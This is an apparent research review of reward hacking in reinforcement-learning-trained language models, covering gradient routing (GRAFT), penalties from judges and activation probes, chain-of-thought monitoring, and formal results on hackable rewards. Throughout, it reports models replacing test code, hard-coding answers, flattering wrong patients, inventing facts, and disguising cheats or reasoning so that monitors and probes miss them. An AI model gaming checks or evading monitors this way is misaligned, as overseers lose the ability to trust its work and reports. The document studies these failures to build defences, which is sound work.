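Training on an undetected cheat updates both adapters, so some of the cheating behaviour could remain in the deployed model. Ward and colleagues suggest several reasons why little of it remains.

If the agent already earns full reward through a detected cheat, an undetected one earns it nothing more and stays rare. This seems to be what happened in Countdown-Code, where the cheats the detector misses never became common during GRAFT training. But it can't explain the toy tasks in which the model kept using undetected cheats throughout.

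Alternatively, what the forget adapter learns from detected cheats may also make undetected cheats more likely. The model then has less left to learn when it produces an undetected cheat, so the retain adapter changes less.

The remaining explanation is absorption, which *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed along with the general technique. Once part of a network has features for a behaviour, related examples strengthen those features, and the network is less likely to build them elsewhere. In one experiment, the researchers confined what a language model learned from the word "California" to a single internal dimension. Words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension, though nobody had labelled them.

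Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested how well this works when some labels are missing. They trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, confined the Spanish to a removable set of parameters, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled. At every rate of missing labels they tested, deleting those parameters removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

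Randomly missing labels are an easier problem than a blind spot, because the labelled examples still include every kind of Spanish story. The direct evidence for absorption in reward hacking is also weak. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the removable parameters, but Ward and colleagues didn't find such a clear separation in exploratory runs on their toy tasks.

### Results in Countdown-Code

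Ward and colleagues compared GRAFT with several other methods on Qwen3-8B. The anchor environment was a set of ordinary programming problems from LeetCode.

| Method | What it does during training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Uses the proxy reward alone | Cheating on most attempts; two of three runs collapsed |
| Penalty | Subtracts reward from flagged attempts | An undetected cheat on about 26% of attempts |
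| Inoculation prompting | Requests or permits cheating in the prompt, then removes that text for deployment | Some cheating remained; lower task performance than GRAFT |
| Preventative steering | Pushes the model's internal activations towards cheating, then stops for deployment | Some cheating remained; lower task performance than GRAFT |
| Anchor environment only | Trains on the LeetCode problems alone | No learned cheating, but little improvement at the arithmetic |
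| GRAFT without routing | Updates both adapters on every attempt, then deletes one | Cheating on about 22% of attempts; task performance equal to GRAFT's |
| GRAFT | Confines updates from flagged attempts to the forget adapter, then deletes it | Cheating on 1.6% of attempts |

Before deletion, the GRAFT model replaced the test on up to 38% of attempts. After deletion, it cheated less often than it had before reinforcement learning. It also solved more problems in a version of the task where cheating is impossible, by about 16 percentage points according to the paper's main text and 19 according to an appendix table. The version without routing gained as much but still cheated, so the routing must account for most of the reduction in cheating.

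Inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT when only half of the problems allowed cheating. The model could keep learning honest arithmetic on the other half, and every method reached about the same task performance.

The penalty also affected behaviour beyond the arithmetic puzzles. On LeetCode problems modified to allow cheating, the model trained with the penalty cheated on about 39% of attempts, mostly by hard-coding the answers to visible tests. The original model cheated on 11.5% of attempts and the deployed GRAFT model on 9.9%. The 39% figure varied considerably between runs.

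### Smaller and larger models

The 135-million-parameter model was trained on six toy tasks, including adding numbers, sorting lists and answering questions about cities. Each task had a detector with a different blind spot, and half of the prompts gave no reward for cheating. When detected cheating was penalised, nearly all the cheating that remained was the kind the detector missed. Dropping flagged attempts from training had the same effect. The model trained with GRAFT cheated less than with any other method tested, and still did better on the tasks than the original model.

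The researchers then weakened the detectors so that they flagged only 50%, 25% or 10% of the cheats they could recognise. GRAFT still led to less cheating than the penalty at all three rates, but often to worse performance on the task.

These toy results come from GRAFT combined with a penalty. The researchers couldn't find a suitable clean environment for such a small model, so for the anchor they used the same task with the forget adapter switched off and penalised flagged attempts. Anchor attempts made up a fifth of each training step. The deployed part of the model therefore had some incentive to look for cheats the detector misses, but on far fewer attempts than under an ordinary penalty.

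In the largest test, researchers used supervised training on Qwen3-32B, so the model imitated a fixed set of examples from *Terminal Wrench* and received no reward. Half of the examples showed an agent cheating, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of those. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt telling it to cheat.

With that prompt, the GRAFT model never cheated. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on roughly 30% of tasks, and a model trained without routing cheated on about 80%. The GRAFT model and the filtered-data model solved about the same number of tasks honestly. GRAFT also outperformed a method that trains the forget adapter on labelled cheats and freezes it before the rest of training.

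Without the prompt, most methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, so the test could not separate them clearly. The version without routing also stayed below 5%, and it solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. Each method had only one training run. The labels were missing at random, so the experiment shows that GRAFT can work with few labels but doesn't test a systematic blind spot. The researchers add that refusing to cheat when told to isn't always desirable, since the model is ignoring an instruction.

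### When GRAFT fails

GRAFT needs an anchor environment, where the model can practise in the form that the developer will deploy. Removing the anchor made no significant difference in Countdown-Code, but on the toy tasks performance fell to nearly zero on two tasks and below the original model's on a third. An environment free of cheating may be hard to find for realistic work. The anchors in the toy and supervised experiments were not entirely free of it, and the researchers suggest that developers could also use easier tasks that they can check thoroughly.

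Deletion also fails to remove cheating if the forget adapter learns only the cheats the detector flags. On the addition task, the detector could initially flag about four-fifths of the model's cheats. When the researchers swapped the flagged and unflagged words, the deployed GRAFT model cheated about 60% of the time. Similar swaps on two other tasks did little harm, because detectable cheats were still a substantial share of the total. A developer can't measure that share without knowing about the undetected cheats.

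GRAFT can't reinforce honest solutions that the model never attempts. In a harder version of the sorting task, the model learned to copy the list on every prompt, including those where copying earned no reward. It stopped producing sorted lists, so training had none to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better here because it reduced the reward for copying, which encouraged the model to try sorting.

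Even when honest attempts are common, they update both adapters, so some of what the model learns from them is lost when the forget adapter is removed. This may be why GRAFT often performs worse on the task than a penalty does. False positives should make this worse, because the retain adapter learns nothing from an honest attempt that is mistakenly flagged. The Countdown-Code detector never flagged honest work, however, so that experiment doesn't show how large this effect would be.

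A developer with several detectors can penalise what a reliable detector flags and use a less reliable one only for routing. How much this would help in practice is unclear. Ward and colleagues chose tasks where penalties were known to produce undetected cheating, and they did not measure how common such tasks are. All of their reinforcement learning experiments used single-turn tasks and detectors with fixed rules, whose blind spots are simpler than those of a language model.

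## What happens when the penalty comes from a model that reads the agent's work?

A monitor can flag cheats that no rule describes, because it responds to everything in the agent's output. But its verdict can also depend on details unrelated to cheating, and training the agent can change those details.

Wong and colleagues, whose simulated monitor supplied the detector rates in the break-even example, also trained a model against real monitors.

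### Three tasks with a loophole

Wong and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on three tasks that each had a flaw in the reward. They ran every condition ten times with different random seeds. The model wrote no reasoning before its answers, and nothing in the prompts suggested cheating.

| Task | Reward | How the model can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3 for passing the tests, plus 0.5 for code that compiles | Replace the function that runs the tests |
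| Medical questions from patients | 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer, or 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient's own suggestion | Agree with patients who are wrong |
| One-paragraph biographies | Number of facts (counted double), share of facts that are true, and writing quality | Invent facts |

In the medical task, the model learned to agree with patients even though a correct answer earns twice as much reward as agreeing with a mistaken patient.

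One monitor was a language-model judge, the much larger Qwen3 235B. It scored each answer from 0 to 10 for reward hacking, using instructions that described reward hacking in general but not the loophole. The other was an activation probe, a small classifier that takes the trained model's internal activations as input. The researchers had fitted it to related behaviour in other settings. For the programming task, for example, they fitted it to deception. They aimed to set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged about 5% of honest work.

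On the programming task, a flag subtracted 3 from the reward, as much as passing the tests added. A run counted as hacked if cheats came to outnumber correct answers or if the answers collapsed into nonsense. All ten unmonitored runs hacked, and so did most runs with either penalty. Training with the judge made the model only slightly better at programming, and training with the probe made it slightly worse.

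### Why accuracy before training was a poor guide

Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

For the 90% monitor, the rewards show why cheating didn't pay. The model was solving about 35% of problems when cheating took hold. If all its code compiles, the average rewards are

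cheating: 0.5 + 3 − (0.9 × 3) = 0.8

trying: 0.5 + (0.35 × 3) − (0.1 × 3) = 1.25

The same sum can be applied to the other monitors, using the error rates that the researchers measured on held-out programming problems before training.

| Monitor | Cheats flagged | Honest work flagged | Cheating earns | Trying earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
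| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The probe missed so many cheats that cheating got more reward than honest work from the start, and with the judge the two got almost the same. The real monitors therefore failed partly because the penalties were too small for their detection rates. But small penalties can't be the whole explanation, because cheating had its largest advantage under the simulated 70% monitor, which still did no worse than the real ones. The model could also make a cheat less likely to be flagged by a real monitor by presenting it differently, which wouldn't work on the simulated monitors because their errors were random.

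A comparison of judges supports this. Before training, the judges Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, a more capable model, had almost the same accuracy (85.7% and 85.2%) and caught the same share of cheats. The agent solved 19.4% of test problems after training against GLM 5.1 and 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. The more capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting a judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

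### How the monitors lost accuracy

In the first three runs against Qwen3 235B, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues then gave the same answers to three judges not used in training, and their accuracy fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. The model being trained had no feedback from these three, so it must have found weaknesses that all four judges share. The researchers caution that stronger judges, or judges given better instructions, might not have these weaknesses.

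The agent evaded the judge mostly through presentation, increasingly adding material that made its cheats look legitimate. One feature of this kind appeared in 29% of cheats under the judge, up from 5% in unmonitored runs. Each such feature correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so a rule against any one of them would probably recover little accuracy.

A model can escape a probe either by writing text that the probe misreads or because training has changed the internal activations that the text produces. To tell these apart, the researchers ran the original model over the trained model's answers and compared the probe's scores on the two models' activations. A lower score on the trained model means the activations have changed, which the researchers call representation drift.

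In the probe runs, misleading text appeared first, and drift followed once cheating was common. The drift was concentrated at the layer the probe read and another nearby. It occurred even though the probe affected training only through a penalty in the reward, and training never directly calculated how to change the model to lower the probe's score.

A probe fitted to the exact cheat did much better. The researchers built one from the cheats in three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the same seeds. The model didn't hack in any of them, and its activations didn't drift. The probe also suppressed cheating on seven new seeds, but the activations drifted about as far as they had with the original probe. In *Steering RL Training*, an earlier three-seed version of the study, a fitted probe eliminated cheating even though it was only about 80% accurate during training, while a simulated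 monitor with 90% accuracy left an average of 15%. However, a developer can only build such a probe after seeing the cheat.

False positives can damage a monitor even when the model never cheats. In one run, a very sensitive probe initially flagged about 60% of answers, all of them honest. By the end it flagged almost nothing, and the model still hadn't cheated. But the model's activations had drifted, though nothing in its answers showed it. When the researchers tested the probe on cheats saved from other runs, its detection rate had fallen from 89% to 48%.

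### How much of the reward the monitor supplies

A monitor that supplies little of the reward can't deter cheating, while one that supplies most of it gives the model more reason to satisfy the monitor than to do the task. Wong and colleagues measured the balance over the first 20 training steps, before cheating emerged:

monitor's share = average of |penalty| / (|reward for compiling| + |reward for correctness|)

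They varied the share by changing the penalty's size, its form and the monitor's threshold. A larger share was correlated with less hacking (−0.65) and, more weakly, with more drift in the probe runs (−0.24, because drift is negative when the probe's score falls). When the penalty was small or the monitor rarely fired, the model had no need to evade the monitor, so it cheated and incurred the occasional penalty.

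In the strongest setting, the penalty rose in proportion to the probe's score, up to twice the reward for correctness. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped attempting the problems and returned trivial or meaningless answers. Only 12 of the study's 670 runs collapsed this way, but they show how false positives and group-relative training can together reinforce giving up. Suppose seven attempts in a group of eight are honest failures that the monitor wrongly flags, and each earns 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. The eighth contains code that compiles but does nothing, and the monitor doesn't flag it, so it earns 0.5. Its advantage is +2.65, so training strongly reinforces doing nothing.

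### Dropping flagged attempts

A developer can also discard flagged attempts, a method Wong and colleagues call screening. A flagged attempt then doesn't count towards the group average, and its reward has no effect on the policy. The monitor can still be wrong, but it no longer pushes rewards below zero.

Screening prevented all representation drift in the probe runs. It did not prevent cheating, because the agent still earned full reward for cheats whose text the probe missed. With a judge, screening had no advantage over a penalty.

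Even with perfect labels, screening failed in four of ten runs. The labels marked an attempt as a cheat only if the model replaced the tests and its solution was wrong. If it replaced the tests but solved the problem, the attempt stayed in training and earned full reward, which reinforced replacing the tests. Cheats then became common even though training had discarded every one. With a penalty, cheats stay in training and earn less than correct solutions, so the model can learn to avoid them.

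*Steering RL Training* had found a hint of the same problem. With perfect labels, cheating was near zero after training with a penalty and 0.9% after screening. That difference looked minor with three seeds, and the failures became clear only with ten.

### What better designs achieved

Easier problems reduced cheating without any change to the monitor. All ten unmonitored runs hacked on the standard programming problems, where the model's starting performance was 20%, compared with six on an easier set, where it started at 49%. On the easier set, cheating also began about 70 steps later, and the trained models solved 4 percentage points more of the same test problems. Doubling the length of training didn't change the result, so the easier problems had not just postponed the cheating. A cheat has less of an advantage when there are more honest successes in its group.

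Wong and colleagues then applied the lessons from the programming task to the other two tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. For the probes, they also switched from penalties to screening. The table compares cheating in these runs with cheating in the unmonitored runs.

| Task and monitor | Original design | Improved design |
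|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Medical questions, probe | No reduction | Down 22.4 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |

The medical probe worked at a threshold that would normally be unusable. On held-out answers, it caught 75% of cheats but also flagged 48% of honest ones. If the probe were used as a penalty, that many false positives would outweigh the reward for correctness. When it is used for screening, false positives mainly reduce the amount of data the model learns from, and performance fell by only 1.2 points.

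In the biography task, the lower threshold and the more capable judge mattered most. The probe did badly because it caught only about 30% of the fabrications that emerged during training, compared with 68% of those in its own training data. Easier prompts and screening made the result slightly worse for this probe, so not every recommendation applies to every task.

The improved judge stopped the model from inventing facts on a large scale, but the biographies were still less accurate than those from a model trained without the loophole. The reference article supported 32% of their claims, compared with 49% for that model and 11% in the unmonitored runs. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed reward hacking without some loss of performance. The medical judge came closest. It reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole and had no measured effect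 on performance. These results all come from one small model and loopholes that the researchers designed.

### When the monitor reads the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can reveal an intention to cheat that isn't visible in the finished work. A developer can use a monitor to look for such evidence, and can also penalise the model when the monitor finds it.

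Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested such a penalty on coding tasks in 2025. The model learned to keep cheating without making it obvious in its reasoning, according to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay from April 2026. The model could improve its reward either by not cheating or by removing the evidence. When it removes the evidence, the developer loses the clearest record of why the model acted as it did, and the monitor's falling score wrongly suggests that the penalty worked.

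Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, show that a falling monitor score can reveal little about a model's behaviour. Their 8-billion-parameter model wrote short programs and could cheat by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. Two of their monitors cut the model's reasoning short and checked whether it would already give its final answer. A model that plans to hard-code can answer almost immediately, so Zhou and Tao penalised the model for settling on an answer early.

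At the end of training, the median monitor score was zero in all six runs with these penalties. In three of the runs, the model cheated on 9% to 16% of attempts. In the other three, it cheated on 88% to 94%, compared with 98% in a run without a monitor. The models that cheated more had learned to commit later in their reasoning. Runs with the same penalty differed only in their random seed, and a developer could not have used the score to tell a model that cheated occasionally from one that cheated nearly every time.

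A third monitor, an activation probe, was the most accurate of the three before training. Zhou and Tao had tested it on activations from the end of the model's code, but during training it read them at a later point, after an added question about honesty. Its score there was almost zero from the first recorded step, so the model received almost no penalty, and it cheated on at least 95% of attempts in all three runs.

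Baker and colleagues proposed penalising only the model's output and leaving its reasoning alone. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) found that this can still make the reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. And because the output depends on the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking output more likely, in which case training reinforces both. The paper also tested two methods that reduce the problem.

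A flawed reward may be enough by itself to make cheating hard to detect from an agent's reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), the monitors' errors were mostly missed cheats, and the best result was 0.34 on a detection score with a maximum of 1. A more capable monitor raised one version of the score by only 0.09 on average and another by only 0.12, because the reasoning often didn't mention the rewarded behaviour.

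### The case for keeping some monitors out of the reward

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, cites the study by Baker and colleagues to argue that developers should train on a model's final output and never on the tools they use to examine how it produced that output. Training against such a tool teaches the model to defeat it, so the developer loses it when it is most needed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a weaker norm, that developers should prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice" if all else is equal.

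Developers have accidentally broken even the weaker norm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI used a grader that could see the model's reasoning in 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In another article, Redwood Research reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed the reasoning of models including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the training signal and went unnoticed for a long time.

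Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues against a blanket ban on using model internals in training. All training optimises an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow measures based on outputs but forbid those based on internal activations. How easily training breaks each kind of monitor is an empirical question. Nanda is more worried about repeatedly refitting a probe during training, because that could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, a developer may still be able to fit a new one afterwards.

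Critics in the discussion of that essay replied that developers need a detector that training hasn't affected. If a developer trains against a model's activations and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, the activations may just have become misleading. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a literature review from July 2026, proposes as a compromise that developers may train against a monitor if they keep others for checking whose errors are unrelated to the first one's. It therefore considers reasoning monitors riskier to train against than probes, since a developer can fit new probes at other layers, but no reasoning monitor can find a plan that has disappeared from the reasoning.

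The three judges that Wong and colleagues held out of training lost nearly as much accuracy as the one in the reward, so keeping a monitor out of training does not by itself make its errors independent. A developer who penalised cheats with one language model and checked the result with another could therefore be misled by both. A check that runs the code against hidden tests would not share the judges' vulnerability to persuasive presentation.

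### When training against a monitor produced honesty

In other experiments, the model responded to a monitor by becoming honest. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained models to answer questions about facts in their instructions, using a reward that favours lies unless a detector catches them. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share d of lies, the average rewards are

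lying: 2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

truth: 1

With GRPO, the trained model lied in over 85% of its answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, but in only 8% when the detector caught 95%. If the detector missed lies at random, lying would no longer raise the model's average reward once the detector caught more than a third of them. The gap between a third and 70% suggests how much a model can gain by learning which lies the detector misses.

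Two other choices made honesty more likely. One was a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model (KL regularisation). With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the rate of lying was about 90% when this penalty was very weak and fell towards zero as it increased. The other was DPO, a method that trains on a fixed set of responses, so the model can't try variations and see which ones escape detection. Models trained this way lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates.

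Strong drift penalties and DPO both have limits. Keeping the model close to its starting point favoured honesty because the original model was already fairly honest, and developers of reasoning models now tend to use weaker drift penalties. DPO usually produces less capable models than methods that let the model explore. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend keeping a second monitor out of training and using it to check whether the model has adapted to the monitor used in training.

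*The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion for a programming task with a loophole. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, strong penalties from a deception probe, combined with strong drift penalties, made all four models in the study honest. They passed the full tests as often as models that had no incentive to cheat. The activations drifted even during ordinary training without a probe in the reward, and adding the probe did not increase the drift. Wong and colleagues found the opposite, with drift centred on the layer the probe was reading.

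Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, went further in *Features as Rewards* (2026) and used probes as the main source of reward. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model to retract or correct its own false claims. Probes scored each correction, and a judge checked that it was readable and on topic. The reward was the product of these scores. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so that changes in the trained model's activations would not affect the reward.

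The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. The system also inserted corrections into the text as the model wrote. The corrections themselves accounted for 13 points, and their influence on what the model wrote next accounted for 35. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, the original model made about 31% fewer false claims.

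Honesty was easy in all the successful experiments, which may matter as much as the monitor. A model can state a fact from its instructions or withdraw a claim it is unsure of without learning a new skill. The programming problems in the study by Wong and colleagues were much harder, and making them easier reduced cheating even without a monitor. One explanation, from Nanda's essay, is that when the model has a good honest alternative, a monitor only has to be harder to fool than honesty is to learn.

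It is not yet clear how strong the penalty should be when honest success is rare. Taufeeque and colleagues got their best results with strong penalties, while Wong and colleagues found that the strongest ones could make the model stop trying. But Wong and colleagues used the same drift penalty throughout, so they did not test whether a stronger drift penalty would have prevented this.

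## Can any set of penalties rule out reward hacking?

A verifier's score minus any number of penalties is still one number for each attempt, so theorems about proxy rewards apply to the composite reward as they do to the score alone. If the penalty weights change during training, as they do under a constraint, the theorems apply to the reward used at each step.

### When two rewards can disagree

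Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If this cannot happen for any two policies, the proxy and true rewards are an unhackable pair.

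Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a value, and the robot's reward is the total value of the rooms it cleans. The table lists the values in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

| True values | Proxy values | Hackable? | Pair of plans that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms (1 against 0), but its true value is lower (1 against 2) |
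| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy prefers attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone (2 against 1), but their true value is lower (2.5 against 3) |

A proxy reward can leave out a room or ignore differences in value and still be safe, but small changes in the numbers make it unsafe.

The safe rows also depend on the robot not choosing at random whether to clean a room. In the first row, a robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 under both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, scores 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. The worse robot scores higher under the proxy, so the pair becomes hackable if random choices are allowed.

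This happens in general. On the set of all policies that may act at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that a pair is unhackable only if one of the rewards is the same for every policy or the two rank all policies identically. The proof rests on the fact that a policy's average return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = sum over all situations s and actions a of R(s, a) × (how often π takes a in s)

Two sums with different weights generally rise in different directions, so some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. If the agent can make every small change, it can make a harmful one. This argument does not depend on the environment.

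Given this result, the penalties in a composite reward could rule out reward hacking only by correcting every error in the verifier's score so exactly that the total ranks every pair of policies as the true reward does. Potential-based shaping can't repair a score that ranks any policies wrongly, because it leaves all rankings unchanged.

The same result holds when the policies are limited to those whose proxy reward is within any fixed distance of the best, or to those that are almost deterministic. It fails for finite lists of policies, where Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this proof needs an extra condition. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on a line, so a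 list of only two policies can't meet the condition.

A language model samples its output at random, so the exception for finite sets of policies doesn't apply to it. The impossibility result may not apply exactly either, because it assumes a set of policies in which every small change of behaviour is possible, and a network that uses the same parameters in every situation may not be able to make every such change. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite sets that don't allow every small change, one where a safe proxy exists and one where it doesn't.

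### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a harmful pair of policies exists, but training may never move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

This definition of hackability also doesn't account for the size of the harm. If the kitchen's proxy value is 0.9 and its true value is 1, a robot that cleans only the attic, 95% of the time, earns more proxy reward (0.95) than one that always cleans only the kitchen (0.9). The two rewards are therefore a hackable pair, but the loss in true reward is only 0.05, and cleaning all three rooms is still the best policy under both. A penalty with a slightly wrong weight could be hackable in this sense and do almost no damage.

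The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and an enormous true reward, even if training would never find it. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They are more concerned about good behaviour that is simple enough to appear early in training, because the designer may come to trust the proxy before further training lowers the true reward.

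### When training makes accepted errors more common

Moya and colleagues ask when training makes this harmful move. Their pass-or-fail verifier is fixed and never rejects a correct response, so every response is correct and accepted, wrong but accepted, or wrong and rejected. Let p be the share of all responses that the verifier accepts, which is also the average reward, and let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of all responses that are correct is then p(1 − q).

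A composite reward with a gate fits this description, since a flagged attempt counts as rejected. The accepted errors are the cheats the detector misses. The description fits exactly only if the detector never flags honest work.

As training proceeds, correctness falls while reward rises whenever

p × (growth of q) > (1 − q) × (growth of p)

The left side is the loss in correctness as errors make up a larger share of accepted responses, and the right side is the gain from the verifier accepting more responses. If the verifier accepts 60% of responses and 30% of those are errors, each extra percentage point of acceptance adds 0.7 points of correctness, but a simultaneous rise of about 1.2 points in the error share cancels that gain.

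Two forces determine whether the error share grows. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise, as fast as possible, the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses respectively. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, the error share grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

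Moya and colleagues call the term with q "hack bias". Accepted errors earn reward, so they pull the model towards producing more of them, and the pull increases with their share. This term is never negative. The other term, "correctness-to-hack leakage", measures a side effect of learning to move away from rejected responses and towards correct ones. It is positive if this shift also favours errors over correct responses. If the shift favours correct responses instead, the term is negative and can outweigh the hack bias.

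The researchers tested the formula in a simulation where they could calculate every probability exactly. At the start, the verifier accepted two-thirds of responses. The table shows the two terms at that point, calculated from the simulation's settings, and how correctness changed as the reward rose.

| Errors among accepted responses at the start | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
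| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rose |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | Fell throughout |
| 30% | +1 | 1.2 | +2.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| 30% | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Rose |

The last two rows differ from the second only in the features of the rejected responses. Two agents that cheat equally often at the start can therefore end up cheating at very different rates. The first three rows fit the finding from Countdown-Code that removing a few cheating examples before reinforcement learning worked better than any penalty during it. Hack bias has little effect when the starting share of cheating responses is small.

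### Why the training record can't reveal the errors

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't use the training record to determine q or tell whether it is rising, even if the record includes every prompt, response, verdict, parameter value and gradient.

Suppose an agent writes a function that reads dates, and the only date in the tests is 25/12/2026. One passing function reads 03/04 as 3 April. Another reads it as March 4, and treats the first number as the day only when it is too large to be a month. One of these functions is an error that the verifier accepts, but which one depends on whether users write the day or the month first. The verifier gives both functions the same reward, so training proceeds the same way and leaves the same record whichever order users write.

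A monitor that sees only this record must give the same answer in both cases. It is therefore as likely to raise an alarm when every accepted response is correct as when some are errors. Adding the information that errors exist doesn't help it find them, because swapping the correct responses and the errors also leaves the record unchanged. For any given response, the monitor is wrong at least half the time either before or after the swap.

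The exchange also means that a developer cannot fix training using the record alone. The developer wants to make accepted errors rarer without making correct responses rarer, but any adjustment that does this in one case makes correct responses rarer in the other. More training data from the same verifier does not solve this problem.

These results rule out a guarantee that holds whatever the true standard of correctness is. A monitor may still succeed on a particular task, and information from outside the record can distinguish the cases. In the date example, knowing which country the users live in would be enough.

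### Correcting training with audited labels

An audit shows whether an accepted response is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to change the direction in which training moves the model.

1. Sample responses, apply the verifier, and audit some of those it accepts.
2. From the errors that the audits reveal, estimate the direction that would make such errors more likely.
3. Remove from that direction any part that would change the overall acceptance rate.
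4. Move the model as training normally would, and then against the remaining direction.

The third step, projection, is included because correct responses and errors depend on the same parameters, so suppressing errors may also suppress correct responses. If the correction doesn't change the acceptance rate, every accepted error it removes must be replaced by a correct response.

Without projection, the method is a familiar one. In the exact-gradient theory it amounts to training on

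R = S − λ × (1 if an audit finds an error, 0 otherwise)

This is the subtraction form of a composite reward, with an auditor as the detector. The impossibility results therefore don't condemn penalties as such.

The guarantee holds only if the audits cover all the errors the model makes, or at least reveal enough of them for the correction to point the right way. As the model changes, the correction must also stay stronger than the pull towards errors from the verifier's reward. If it does, the error share falls towards a limit, and a stronger correction makes that limit lower. The proof also assumes accurate labels and exact gradients.

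The researchers tested the method on a language model with 500 million parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with a correct last pair and at least one mistake in the other digits, so copying the hint always earned the reward. Earlier training had taught the model to produce correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. The table shows averages over five runs of 20 rounds each.

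| Training | Correct | Accepted errors | Accepted by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Verifier's score alone | 2.2% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Projected correction, every accepted response audited | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.9% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% | 99.5% |
| Correction without projection, every accepted response audited | 98.4% | 1.2% | 99.7% |
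| Correction without projection, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% | 99.5% |

The verifier accepts about 99% of responses in every trained condition, although correctness ranges from 2% to 98%. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for auditing them all.

Projection made learning faster but didn't improve the final result. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it. By the end, the version without projection was ahead by less than the variation between runs.

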